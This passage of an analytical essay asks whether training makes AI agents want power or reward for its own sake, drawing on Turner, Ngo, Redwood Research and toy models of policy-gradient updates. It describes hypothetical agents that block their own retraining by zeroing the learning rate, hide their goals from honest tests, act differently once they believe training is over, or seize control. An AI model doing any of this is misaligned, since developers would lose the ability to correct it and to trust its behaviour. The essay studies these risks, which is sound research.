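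### Foreseeing a change of values

Turner's agent does protect its values. Turner supposes that seeking power keeps leading to reward as training continues, so the drive for power grows stronger relative to the others. This fits poorly with his claim that the diamond value strengthens the most because it is involved in every reward, and he doesn't explain why the balance would shift. But if it does, the agent can foresee the shift.

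Turner uses an example about pretzels to explain how an agent would learn to predict its own behavior. Someone who wants pretzels only when they are near a bag of them will wrongly predict that they will walk past the bag, unless they know this about themselves. An agent likewise has to learn which situations activate which of its values, and then how training changes those values. If it predicts that more training would make it care less about diamonds, it can then predict that it will make fewer diamonds, and its current diamond value gives it a reason not to let the training go ahead. Omohundro described the same tendency to protect one's goals, but here it works against a drive for power.

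Besides the danger from training, the agent has to guard against the risk that its drive for power will be more active in the outside world than it was in training, or that one of its values will suddenly lead it to modify itself in that value's favor. The agent could limit how active any one value can become. It could test each update on a copy of itself in a sealed-off environment, and go back to an earlier version if its values had drifted too far. It could also block an update by temporarily setting the learning rate, which controls the size of updates, to zero. Turner thinks an AI would be better at this than people are at aligning AI, because it could inspect its own network, compare it with earlier versions and run experiments on copies.

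All of this requires the agent to control its own training. The company would presumably want to keep retraining its office agent, and would see an agent that overrode its updates as a serious problem. Foresight alone won't stop the drift if the company stays in control. An agent that took control would already have gained power over its developers, who could no longer correct it if its values were bad.

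Turner also admits that foresight can fail. He has sometimes thought that opening a certain web page would change his values in a way he didn't want, and opened it anyway. An agent might also miss a change that appears only in rare circumstances. Turner's deliberately unrealistic example is an update that makes the agent stop pursuing diamonds whenever it sees a red object.

The more basic limitation is that an agent uses foresight to protect whichever values dominate when it acquires that foresight. Turner's argument begins with an agent that still mainly wants diamonds. An agent that mainly wanted power would have the same reason to block training that made it care more about diamonds.

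#### Would the strongest value survive?

Soares doubts that an agent would still want diamonds after reflection, even if it mainly wanted diamonds beforehand. His example is a person who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. Although the enjoyment is much stronger, the person may keep the unease and lose the enjoyment after thinking it over. Reflection can also resolve the same inconsistency in opposite ways. Most people probably couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one after another, but people can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this might decide to care more about people far away, or to care less about people nearby. Soares sees nothing in the diamond story that shows reflection would favor diamonds.

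Turner replied that an agent choosing among possible future values would compare them by their consequences. If it mainly wants diamonds when it makes the choice, it will reject values that lead to few of them. He agreed that a strong value can lose out when other powerful values directly oppose it, as may happen to the enjoyment of mocking rivals. But he didn't think a value could disappear for just any reason. Diamonds and power both require energy, for instance, but valuing one doesn't in itself mean opposing the other, so the agent may have no reason to eliminate either value.

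Turner's reply makes it likely that a value will survive if it controls the agent's reflection, but the value that was strongest in everyday behavior may not be the one in control. A commenter on Soares's reply argued that the values closest to the agent's planning would have the most influence on the outcome, and suggested drives for power and for doing science as candidates. Other values would be more like the urge to eat ice cream when you see it, and the planning part of the agent would treat them as quirks to work around. Turner's diamond value is not such a quirk, since the agent uses it to make and improve long-term plans. The office agent's concern for customers might well be one, if it only ever prompts a polite reply to a complaint.

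Soares's critics and defenders also argued about a human parallel. Evolution selected people for having descendants but also gave them other motives, such as curiosity. One commenter asked sarcastically whether people would stop having children as they became smarter and more powerful. Another answered that people with more education and income do tend to have fewer children, partly because contraception and new ways to spend money make it easier to satisfy other motives. The first replied that most people in rich countries still don't give up having children for the sake of education. So the other motives have become much more influential but not dominant. The parallel is loose, because evolution did not tie a wish for children to every reward a person receives.

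### A settlement with a share for power

In the last part of the story, the agent reconciles its values. Before this, it sometimes acts in ways that are bad for all of them. For example, it might look at some nearby diamonds and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere, when it could have acquired the 100 first and looked at the nearby ones later. A policy that avoids such mistakes can be better for some of its values and worse for none. The agent therefore has reason to modify itself until it follows one consistent policy that takes account of diamonds, power and even victories in games. Turner calls this a *values handshake*.

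Turner expects the agreement between an agent's values to involve something like trade. If one kind of comet is better for making diamonds and another for making staples, an agent that values both can use each kind for what it suits best. His best guess is that each value gets a share roughly in proportion to its strength, although weak ones, such as his own wish to avoid spiders, might get nothing. This makes him more hopeful about agents with many values, because the more values are included, the likelier it is that people would want the agent to have at least one of them. He would much rather be certain that 10% of the reachable universe goes to good ends than have a 20% chance that all of it does.

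One critic replied that a mixture of values need not produce a mixture of behavior, because a group of values that usually favors the same plans will control what the agent does if its combined weight is large enough. Drives for money, computing power, open options and survival look like a natural group of this kind, and Ngo also suggests this when he describes them merging into a single goal. Turner's proportional shares would prevent such a group from taking control, but he offers them as a guess about how the agreement would go.

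A drive for power is also hard to fit into such an agreement. Making diamonds uses up energy, as does pursuing almost any other value, while a drive to have resources for their own sake favors keeping them. This conflict might not matter for a long time, because an agent that plans to make a vast number of diamonds will probably begin by building up energy and machinery, which serves both values. The values conflict when the agent has to spend those resources, and the terms of the agreement then matter a great deal.

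Context-bound values face a further difficulty, because Turner describes the handshake as an agreement among the values that are active when it takes place. If the office agent reorganized its values during a forecasting job, its concern for customers might not influence the result. A careful agent could avoid this by deliberately thinking about customers first, but its concern for customers, the value best able to give it a reason to do so, would be inactive.

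### Before the agent can reflect

An agent must understand its own values and training to prevent drift or reach the settlement. Until it does, training can change the balance between its values without resistance. Suppose the diamond value starts with a strength of 10 and gains 1 a month, while the drive for power starts at 4 and gains 2 a month. They are level after six months. If the agent gains control of its values after four months, the diamond value is ahead by 14 to 12 and can stay ahead. After eight months, the drive for power is ahead by 20 to 18, and the agent will use its foresight to protect that drive instead.

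Turner's main answer is that values learned early tend to persist. Once the diamond value reliably earns reward, training is less likely to build up alternatives to it. He says this gives the concept of a diamond "job security". Later rewards strengthen and extend the existing value, until the reflex of approaching visible diamonds becomes an ability to plan for distant ones.

This case depends on *path dependence*, the extent to which what a network learns first affects what it learns later. A commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* said its story relies mainly on path dependence and questioned whether this works in very large networks. As networks grow, each update changes them less, so the order of the updates may matter less. An update also strengthens everything in the network that would have contributed to the rewarded action, which could include the drive for power as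 well as the diamond value. The commenter was unsure whether network size weakens path dependence, since developers usually train larger networks on more data, which might preserve the overall effect. Successful parts of a network might also take capacity from less successful ones early on, leaving them little chance to catch up.

Turner replied that good learning algorithms may well have helpful properties like this, especially since some people keep their values as they learn. He also cited *Let's Agree to Agree*, which reports that different neural networks learn the examples in a dataset in a similar order. He took this as a sign that experiments on today's networks can be used to predict how the early training of later ones will go. The finding doesn't show that what a network learns first will keep its influence.

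Another commenter pointed out that the account jumps from simple reflexes to values that negotiate almost like rational agents, and asked what happens in between. Turner agreed that the gap is substantial. It matters here because an agent at this intermediate stage may already plan well enough for training to reward it often for seeking power, but not yet be able to notice how this is changing its other values.

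Path dependence also might not preserve the values developers want. In Turner's scenario, developers teach the agent to want diamonds before they give it tasks in which power is useful. If the company instead trains its office agent on all hundred kinds of job from the start, keeping spare money will earn reward as early as being considerate to customers does, and in more kinds of job. Whatever protects early values would then also protect the drive for money.

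## The case that such goals stay means, or that reward-seeking wins

Turner's diamond story and the argument that power takes over both assume that repeated reward gives the agent a lasting desire for power for its own sake. Some critics doubt this, because an agent that can plan can work out when money or computing power would help and doesn't need to want them otherwise. Others accept that broad training favors a broad final goal, but expect that goal to be reward or something close to it.

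### An agent that works out when money helps

People usually don't drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know the chocolate is gone. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives this example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) and observes that people handle means and ends well in everyday life, even though they get confused when they discuss the distinction in the abstract. Once they stop believing the store has chocolate, they no longer want to make the trip, and they don't have to unlearn the desire.

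An office agent that planned like this would decide in each job whether to rent a machine. Suppose finishing a job earns 10 points and renting a machine deducts 1. In eighty kinds of job, the machine raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, which is worth 2 points on average. In the other twenty, it makes no difference. Over one job of each kind, an agent that rents only where the machine helps scores an average of 80 points more than one that never rents. An agent that always rents loses 20 points on the jobs where the machine doesn't help, so its advantage is only 60. Training on the score should therefore favor planning over a fixed desire to rent machines.

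A craving for machines would also distort decisions in the eighty kinds of job where machines do help. According to *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, an event's instrumental value depends on its expected consequences, so adding it to the value of the result may count the same good twice. If the office agent credits a machine with 2 points for its help with the forecast and another 2 for its own sake, it will give up as many as 4 points to get a machine worth 2.

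However, training favors planning less strongly when waste goes unpenalized or when planning itself lowers the score. If the agent loses no points by leaving money unspent, training does nothing to discourage hoarding it in the twenty kinds of job. If working out whether a machine would help takes 0.3 points off the score for each job, the planner's lead falls from 80 points to 50, and always renting becomes the better policy. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, likewise suggest that habits and drives tied to particular contexts may have an advantage because they are faster than reasoning back from a distant goal. So a capable agent might still end up with a stored tendency to acquire resources, at least where planning carries a large penalty and waste carries little or none.

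### Limits that come with a means

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, argue that wanting something as a means differs in kind from wanting it as an end. They imagine someone whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake, and who has run out of cocoa powder. This person won't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, but it would be a disaster if it melted while they were out buying cocoa. The goal of getting cocoa therefore comes with unstated limits, because the baker must not ruin anything else the cake requires.

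The limits are broader for a chef who bakes the cake to help a restaurant succeed in the long term. This chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so it makes sense to avoid wasting ingredients that any dish might need, and to put the eggs back where the other chefs will look for them. Clean plates, counter space and money help with almost every dish. A chef who cared only about this one cake might grab all of them at the start, but one who cares about the restaurant leaves them for colleagues and clears a counter when it is easy to do so.

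If the company runs many copies of its office agent, a copy that wants computing power only to serve the company should leave machines free for copies with more urgent work, while one that wants computing power as an end in itself would have to be made to share. Such restraint only protects the larger plan, however, so money could still dominate as a means.

Wentworth and Lorell take the idea further and ask whether a mind needs a final goal at all. It might instead avoid interfering with the things most goals require, and so avoid interfering with most people. They hope this would make an AI *corrigible*, meaning it would let people correct it or shut it down. The researcher Max Harms objected that the chefs cooperate because they already share an end, which explains their behavior without any special theory of means. Harms predicted that an agent with only convergent goals would turn the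 universe into batteries, computers and robots, and saw no reason for it to respect anyone else's final goals. A reply in the comments argued that such an agent would adopt the limits as well as the wish for resources, so it would build robots only where this didn't interfere with other plans.

But the agent needs some reason to care about those whose plans it might disrupt. Wentworth and Lorell themselves say that the chef might happily ruin the plans of a taxi driver in another city. Another commenter described a camping trip on which a friend played loud dance music in the middle of the night. The others thought it was harmless because nobody was around for hundreds of meters, while the commenter worried about the sleeping squirrels and pigeons. A further commenter pointed out that the argument fails in war and law enforcement, where the purpose is to get in the way of someone else's plans.

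These objections concern the agent without a final goal. The narrower claim about cakes and restaurants holds up well, but it describes what means are like and leaves open whether training produces agents that keep them as means. Wentworth and Lorell suggest testing this by training a system on shared goals alongside many copies of itself. The company in the example instead scored each job separately during training, so its agent never lost points for taking a machine that another copy needed.

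### What an intrinsic drive would add

Gwern doubts that there is any difference to find between seeking power as an end and seeking it as a means. Turner's predictions, such as power-seeking without a larger plan, already fit any flexible agent that has to handle a wide variety of tasks. Precautions such as adding an extra check to new code or buying insurance usually achieve nothing, but occasionally they help. The same is true of savings, even if the agent can't say what they are for.

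Gwern also argued that every agent has to stop deliberating at some level and just act. A muscle "intrinsically" contracts when it gets the signal, but the movement still serves a purpose. If part of a network seeks power without evaluating what the power is for, that may only be how the agent carries out an instrumental drive.

A reader sent Turner the objection and paraphrased his reply in the discussion. According to the paraphrase, Turner said that Gwern had it backwards. In his view, the parts of the network are only machinery and want nothing, while the agent as a whole wants power and doesn't seek it as a step in some broader plan. Gwern did not understand this answer and did not continue the discussion. Another reader still thought that Turner was describing an instrumental drive, but suggested that the new idea might be that the agent would tend to seek too much power, like someone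 who only has a hammer, even in tasks where the best strategy involves none.

With this suggestion, an experiment could address the dispute. Gwern is right that the two accounts predict the same behavior as long as savings usually help, but they predict different behavior when acquiring more resources visibly harms the task. Suppose a customer needs a booking canceled by noon, and the office agent can see that setting up a rented machine would take until one o'clock. If the agent wants machines only as a means, it cancels the booking, but if it wants them for their own sake, it should sometimes rent the machine and miss the deadline, knowing how this harms the customer.

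One missed deadline would not show that the agent wants computing power for its own sake, since it may only be following what Ngo calls a heuristic. To rule that out, the experimenter could offer computing power in a form that never appeared in training, such as a voucher from another department, and see whether the agent makes an extra effort to get it. A devaluation test would rule out that the agent is saving for later jobs.

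An agent's beliefs could be at fault instead of its wants. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an AI that loses reward because it didn't write an answer known to be wrong into its code to pass a faulty test. Training might make it want to pass such tests, or believe that the developers want it to. An office agent could similarly have learned to overestimate how much machines help. If so, good evidence to the contrary should change its behavior, whereas a final goal would persist despite that evidence.

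Finally, whether a drive dominates depends on how much the agent gives up for it. An agent that sacrifices 1% of its completed jobs for spare computing power wants that power for its own sake, but the drive does not dominate.

### If breadth decides, why not reward?

Ngo's own argument implies that if the most broadly reinforced goal comes to dominate, that goal should be reward rather than money. Mallen and Shlegeris generalize this point into an account of what AIs will want.

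They describe an AI's decisions as the product of many *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence its actions. A pattern is *fit* to the extent that the behavior it causes leads the training process, or the developers, to give it more influence. They expect general patterns to gain more influence than narrow ones. Training a language model on one text teaches it a little about that text, but also strengthens general rules that help it predict many others. Similarly, an agent may enter a new training environment where none of its special-purpose motives applies, but where it knows which actions would score well. Training will then strengthen whatever motive led it to use that knowledge.

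Mallen and Shlegeris compare goals using a chain of causes. The AI's actions affect its reward, reward affects which patterns have influence once the AI is in use, and that influence affects the wider world. *Fitness-seekers* have influence itself, or a close cause of it such as reward, as their final goal. *Schemers* want something that influence could bring them, such as a world full of paperclips, and seek a high score as a means to it. A *kludge* is a mixture of narrower motives that together happen to score well. All three can produce nearly the same behavior in training.

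Power can come before or after reward in this chain. Gathering resources during a coding task helps cause the reward, while long-term power follows it, because an AI that people keep using has more chances to gain power. A drive to gather resources does not maximize fitness on its own, since some rewards depend on other things. An AI that wants long-term power, like the deceptively aligned agent Ngo describes, can be much fitter because it has a reason to score well on every task.

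This is a serious problem for the simple argument from breadth. The office agent's taste for spare money comes before the reward, and lowers its score in some jobs. To compete with a desire for reward, that taste would have to grow into a long-term ambition, and the agent would have to understand that high scores serve that ambition. Broad reinforcement alone doesn't explain how the taste becomes an ambition.

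### Kinds of fitness-seeker

Reward is only one of the goals that fit this description. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), a follow-up by Alex Mallen, distinguishes several. A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants the highest reward for the current episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward. A *return-on-the-action seeker* cares only about what will reinforce its present action. In basic policy-gradient training, that is the return

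G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ shrinks later rewards. When the only reward comes at the end of a task, as is common for language models, every action in the task gets credit for that same reward. The two kinds of agent then behave identically, and training can't tell them apart.

A *deployment influence-seeker* wants to be the one doing the work once the AI is in use, even if it has to give up reward. Developers could in principle distinguish it from a reward-seeker with an *honest test*, in which they truthfully offer the AI full control over its own training inside a sealed-off system. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even though it knows the developers will then probably not use it, while an influence-seeker should decline so that its goal stays hidden.

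However, the AI may not believe the test is honest. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) reports that one model responded to almost any such setup by speculating at length about what the testers wanted it to think they wanted, which left its behavior open to nearly any interpretation. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes another approach, which is to train a model on invented documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so that pleasing the grader and doing the intended task require different actions.

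### Means that wither

An AI that scores well for the sake of long-term power needs extra reasoning: it has to remember that reward is only a means, and be ready to stop pursuing it when something else would bring more power. Redwood Research suggests that this reasoning may fade if it is never needed in training. For the office agent, scoring well might be the right step toward long-term wealth in every one of thousands of jobs. Thinking about wealth would then never change what it did, and eventually the agent might just pursue the score.

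This would be terminalization, but the means that becomes an end would be reward, and the ambition for power would disappear. People who expect power to become a final goal because it was so often useful therefore have to explain why high scores, which were useful even more often, would not become one too.

The withering argument is incomplete because disuse alone does not make a network lose anything. There must also be some pressure toward a simpler or faster version. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest both pressures as possible reasons but do not measure their strength. Redwood Research also notes that the argument counts against influence-seekers, since their readiness to give up reward for influence may go unused in training too. Developers' tests might exercise that readiness and preserve it, but they would also exercise a schemer's reasoning.

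Mallen and Shlegeris mention a counterargument, that a vast number of long-term goals would lead an AI to scheme, while comparatively few would make it a fitness-seeker. One commenter objected that counting goals is worthless without an account of which goals networks tend to learn. Thorstad made a similar objection to the power-seeking theorems.

### Why reward might not win either

The argument for reward-seeking is that an agent with any other goal will sometimes face conflicts between that goal and reward. Pursuing the goal will then lower its score, so training will push it toward seeking reward. Kokotajlo gives this as the main argument for thinking that Agent-3 will want reward, and then lists reasons to doubt it. The reward process may be accurate enough that doing the intended task always scores best. Conflicts may be too rare to matter before training ends. And most people are not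 obsessed with their own reinforcement, although drug addicts may come close. Of the three forecasters, Kokotajlo puts the chance that reward features prominently in Agent-3's goals at 50%, Lifland at 20% and Larsen at 5%.

Training also reinforces only what an agent tries. Mallen and Shlegeris note that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever attempting certain tricks that would have raised their scores. An early penalty may also discourage an agent from using a trick before it finds a subtler version that works. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their account won't predict an agent's motives well if training is strongly path-dependent. Two mathematical models from 2026 reach different results. In *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training lets reward-seeking win even when it is very unlikely at the start. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*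 shows how strategies that a model tries early can get further and further ahead.

A kludge of narrow motives may also survive. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, one motive for each might be enough to get nearly the highest possible score. The office agent could then have one set of habits for jobs that customers rate and another for software that has to pass tests, with no general interest in reward. Shard theory would predict something like this. Such a mix could also include a taste for spare money as one motive among many.

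These replies weaken the case for reward-seeking more than they support the case for power-seeking. If training is too short, too narrow or too dependent on its early stages for the broadest goal to win, then we can't conclude that power-seeking will win from the fact that it is a broad goal.

### From reward back to power

A reward-seeking agent may want much less than one that seeks power for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) points out that people would need few resources to give many fitness-seekers almost everything they want. For example, a company could promise its agent the maximum reward as long as the agent appears to cooperate. Such agents may also have little reason to help each other, since each cares about its own reward, and one copy would report another if that earned it a higher score.

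Power remains useful as a means to both reward-seekers and influence-seekers. A sufficiently capable reward-seeker might find that taking control is the most reliable way to secure its reward. An influence-seeker has an even more direct reason to take control, because nobody can replace it once it has total power. The usefulness of power would then determine how such an agent acts in its most important conflicts with people, even though power never became a final goal.

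A small drive for power could also become more important once training is over. Redwood Research considers agents whose interest in reward depends on how likely they think it is that they are still in training. Suppose the office agent gives money a constant weight of 3, and gives reward a weight of 10 times that probability. When it thinks the probability is 90%, reward has a weight of 9 and the agent favors it over money. At 20%, reward has a weight of 2 and the agent favors money. The agent could therefore choose reward in every conflict the developers observe, then choose money in most of the later ones.

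Training might prevent this by favoring agents that always act as if they were in training, because an agent that wrongly believed training was over would slack off and lose reward. Redwood Research thinks this pressure may be weak, particularly if an agent in real use becomes more certain that training is over than it ever was during training.

Reflection might shift the balance in the same direction. An agent that wants reward on its current task has little reason to make sure it will still want that next year, while an agent with a long-term goal has reason to preserve that goal. "Reward" is also a poor guide to situations far from training, such as what to do with full control over the reward process or with the stars. Redwood Research therefore thinks it somewhat likely that even a minor long-term goal would win out, though the goal could be something other than power. But it also notes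 that changing one's future motives has immediate effects, so short-term motives, or a rule against drifting away from what the developers want, may give an agent just as much reason to intervene.

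## Whether wider reinforcement makes a drive stronger

Ngo's argument, Turner's diamond story and the case for reward-seeking all rely on a drive being reinforced in many situations, but none explains how those rewards combine to determine the drive's strength. The update rule used in training gives part of the answer.

### Why frequent reward doesn't mean endless growth

After each action, a policy-gradient method changes the network's adjustable numbers, θ, by

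Δθ = η × A(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. The learning rate η sets the size of every step. A is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the action did than expected:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the average total reward that follows when the agent takes action a in situation s. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over all the actions the agent might take in s, weighted by how likely it is to take each one. Simple versions of the method use the raw reward in place of the advantage, but averaged over many attempts, both change the network in the same direction.

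In the earlier example of the rented machine, a finished job earns 10 points and renting the machine deducts 1. Suppose the machine raises the chance of success from 70% to 90%. Renting then brings 8 points on average, and not renting brings 7. An agent that rents half the time expects 7.5 points, so renting has an advantage of 0.5. An agent that rents 99% of the time expects 7.99 points, so renting has an advantage of only 0.01. A finished job still earns 10 points, but those points now hardly change how often the agent rents.

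*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a simple setting in which each action in each situation has its own adjustable number. On average, that number changes in proportion to how often the agent reaches the situation, how often it takes the action there, and the action's advantage. For renting, the product of the last two factors is 0.25 at first and about 0.01 once the agent rents 99% of the time. Mei and colleagues prove that the agent's shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates, and that this method can't shrink it faster. The preference for renting therefore keeps growing, but going from 99% to 99.9% takes roughly ten times as many updates as reaching 99% did.

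Something similar happens in GRPO, a widely used method for training language models to reason. The model answers a problem several times, and an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if k of G answers are right, the update for that problem is

(√(k(G − k)) / G) × (s₊ − s₋)

where s₊ is the average direction that would make the right answers more likely, and s₋ is the same for the wrong answers. With eight answers, the number in front is 0.5 when four are right, 0.33 when seven are right and zero when all eight are right. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would teach the model nothing. GRPO's updates do shrink more slowly than those of the basic method. With large groups, an update at 99% reliability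 is about a fifth of its size at 50%, compared with a twenty-fifth without GRPO's rescaling.

The difference s₊ − s₋ matters even more for a drive, because the update strengthens whatever separates right answers from wrong ones. If the office agent saves money in every attempt at a job, successful or not, that habit cancels out of the update. The agent could therefore earn rewards in eighty kinds of job without its drive for money getting much stronger.

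Harder tasks can make the drive grow again. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, recommends discarding problems that the model gets right every time or wrong every time, and sampling more until the batch is full. If the remaining problems require more money or machines than the agent usually gets, the attempts that seek more will again succeed more often. So a drive grows in situations where seeking *more* than the agent already does would raise the score. Breadth of reinforcement, as Ngo uses the idea, also includes situations where the agent already seeks enough.

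### How getting resources can earn credit before a job is done

Some training methods also use a *value function*, a learned estimate of V(s). "Value" here means predicted reward, not something the agent cares about. In PPO, a common method of this kind, training gives an action credit by comparing the predictions before and after it:

δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and γ shrinks later rewards. Suppose γ is 1 and the office agent has never rented a machine. It expects 7 points before renting and 9 afterwards, and renting has an immediate reward of −1, so δ = −1 + 9 − 7 = +1. Because δ is positive, training can strengthen the decision to rent before anyone knows whether the job will succeed, much as an animal may come to work for a signal that food is on its way.

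This could happen with resources in many tasks. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the power-seeking theorems to a wide range of non-optimal decision-makers. The theorems suggest that situations rich in resources should often get high predictions. A value function trained on all the tasks might learn that extra money generally predicts a higher score. Suppose it learns this from the eighty kinds of job where machines help and wrongly applies it to the other twenty. Renting a useless machine would then also earn a credit of +1, although it lowers the score by 1. Training could therefore, for a time, reward getting resources whether or not they are useful.

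Further training should correct the error, because jobs with useless machines will keep ending with fewer points than predicted. The credit also fades where machines do help, because once the agent always rents, it expects 8 points beforehand, and δ = −1 + 9 − 8 = 0.

The credits also cancel over a whole job. If γ is 1, each prediction after the first is added once and subtracted once, so the credits add up to the actual reward minus the first prediction. Collecting money that never helps with the job therefore gains the agent nothing overall. A PPO setting called λ determines how much this protects against a mistaken value function, by controlling how much of what happens later counts toward an action's credit. The cancellation is complete when λ is 1, because everything later counts, while a wrong prediction does the most damage when λ is 0, because only the next change in prediction counts.

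GRPO has no value function and gives every part of an answer the same credit. In a model trained with GRPO, a drive for resources would have to develop from the scores for whole attempts.

### A toy model of shared and local weights

The following toy model is only an illustration of how rewards from different contexts might add up, and its numbers do not describe any real agent. In each context, the agent either takes a certain action or doesn't. The chance that it does is the logistic function

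1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is the sum of the weights active in that context. A sum of 0 gives a chance of 50%, 2.2 gives 90% and 4.4 gives 98.8%. Each context has a *local weight* of its own, which stands for a context-bound value. A *shared weight*, which stands for a drive, is active in several contexts. All weights start at zero and learn at the same rate, and training mixes the contexts together until each sum reaches its target.

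An update in any context changes that context's local weight and the shared weight by the same amount. The shared weight therefore equals the sum of the local weights in the contexts where it is active.

#### Reward in every context

Suppose training rewards seeking resources in all ten contexts until the drive and the local weight in each context sum to 4.4. By then, updates have shrunk to about a twentieth of their original size. The drive ends up at 4.0 and each local weight at 0.4. In a new context where only the drive is active, the agent seeks resources 98% of the time.

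This example supports the view that broadly reinforced drives spread to new situations, because most of the learning goes into the shared weight. With n contexts, the drive's weight is 4.4 × n / (n + 1), so it can't exceed 4.4. It is 2.2 for one context, 4.0 for ten and 4.36 for a hundred, so after the first few contexts, adding more strengthens the drive very little. The example doesn't show whether the drive would dominate, because nothing in it opposes the drive.

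#### Reward with exceptions

Now suppose training rewards seeking resources in eight contexts and penalizes it in two, until the sums are +4.4 and −4.4. The drive's weight d then has to satisfy

d = 8 × (4.4 − d) + 2 × (−4.4 − d)

which gives d = 2.4. The local weights are 2.0 in the rewarded contexts and −6.8 in the penalized ones.

In the two penalized contexts, the local value of −6.8 outweighs the drive, and the agent seeks resources only about 1% of the time, as people who trust context-bound values would expect. But in a new context only the drive is active, and the agent seeks resources 92% of the time. That supports Ngo's expectation that the drive will generalize better than the values that restrain it. The drive weakens as exceptions become more common. Its weight is 0.4 times the difference between the numbers of rewarded and penalized contexts, so with five of each it would be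 zero.

#### Competition with a broader value

The drive for resources ends up weaker when a broader value promotes the same action. Training rewards the task's own action, such as sending the customer a finished forecast, in all ten contexts. A common value, perhaps a wish to do what the company asked, is active in all ten and promotes that action, as does the drive in the eight contexts where it is active. The common value ends up at 3.27 and the drive at 1.01.

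A modest difference in breadth thus produces a threefold difference in weight. The common value has to contribute more in the two contexts without the drive, and it gains more than two-thirds of its final weight there. Once it is strong, the drive gains little weight in the other eight contexts. This supports Turner's expectation that a value present at every reward will become the strongest. It supports reward-seeking just as well if the agent thinks about reward in all ten contexts.

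The comparison covers only the task's own action, though. The drive could have a much larger weight on actions that gather resources, so these numbers don't show what the agent would do if gathering resources meant leaving the forecast unfinished.

### How real networks share what they learn

The toy model divides each update equally between the shared and local weights, which real networks may not do. In *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, Lippl and Lindsey (2023) study how networks that learn two tasks together use features, the patterns they detect in their input. They find that these networks tend to use the same features for both tasks and few features overall. In the simplest networks they analyze, training from small starting weights approximately minimizes a penalty of 2√(a² + b²), summed over all features, where a and b measure how strongly each task uses a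 feature. The penalty is 2.83 if both tasks use the same feature with a strength of 1, and 4 if each uses a separate feature with that strength.

The size of a network's starting weights also matters. Lippl and Lindsey describe an earlier result for simple networks that learn one task. Networks that start with large weights find the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which tends to rely on many weights. The toy model's solutions also minimize this sum. Networks that start with small weights instead minimize the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favors solutions that rely on only a few weights. The toy model's results become more extreme when it minimizes absolute values instead of squares.

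| What training rewards | Work spread out | Work concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking resources in all ten contexts | Drive 4.0; local weights 0.4 | Drive 4.4; local weights 0 |
| Seeking resources in eight contexts, with a penalty in two | Drive 2.4; local weights 2.0 and −6.8 | Drive 4.4; local weights 0 and −8.8 |
| The task's own action, with a common value active in ten contexts and the drive in eight | Common value 3.27; drive 1.01 | Common value 4.4; drive 0 |

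If training is biased toward using few features, the drive keeps its full strength of 4.4 even when training penalizes it in four of the ten contexts, because a strong drive with four exceptions has a total weight of 39.6, while ten separate local weights would add up to 44. But the same bias reduces the drive to zero when it competes with a value that is active in every context. The bias therefore makes breadth matter more, without favoring resources in particular.

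*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) shows that shared parts of a network can also come to dominate by learning faster. The networks in the paper carry information from one of several inputs to one of several outputs. A network can use a separate pathway for each combination of input and output, or one pathway that many combinations share. The shared pathway learns from every combination that uses it, so it solves the task sooner and leaves the separate pathways with little error to correct. It also learns faster as it grows, because the layers of the network multiply each other's effects. The toy model leaves out this acceleration, so it may understate the advantage of sharing.

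In these experiments, networks with ten inputs and ten outputs reliably learned the shared solution only once training covered about 40% of the combinations, and tests with images gave a similar figure. Networks that started with large weights learned the trained combinations but formed separate representations and failed on new combinations. All the combinations also required the same underlying mapping, so the results don't show what happens when one context penalizes what another rewards.

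### When a new situation resembles an old one

In the toy model, the new context activates only the drive and none of the local weights. Real situations usually resemble some training situations more than others, and this resemblance can matter more than how widely the drive was reinforced. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. A model trained only on the insecure code also behaves badly in conversations unrelated to code. But when the mixture was 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked for answers in a template that looked like code, the figure rose to 25%.

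The standard questions looked like ordinary conversation, and the 10% of training examples that resembled them influenced the model's answers more than the insecure code did. The broadest training therefore doesn't always determine how a model behaves in new situations. For the office agent, a few kinds of job that resemble an unfamiliar situation might likewise matter more than the eighty that rewarded saving money. However, the experiment used imitation of written examples, and reinforcement learning may attach behavior to contexts differently.

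Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code first and ordinary conversations afterwards. Even after 10,000 conversations, the models still gave misaligned answers to prompts with cues from the code training. The toy model gives a similar result if the company trains the agent in the eight rewarded contexts one at a time and then in the two penalized ones. The drive falls to −2.2 and the agent seeks resources in only 10% of new contexts, but it still does so half the time in the first context where it was rewarded for it. Late penalties could therefore make the agent look restrained in most tests while the habit persists where it first formed.

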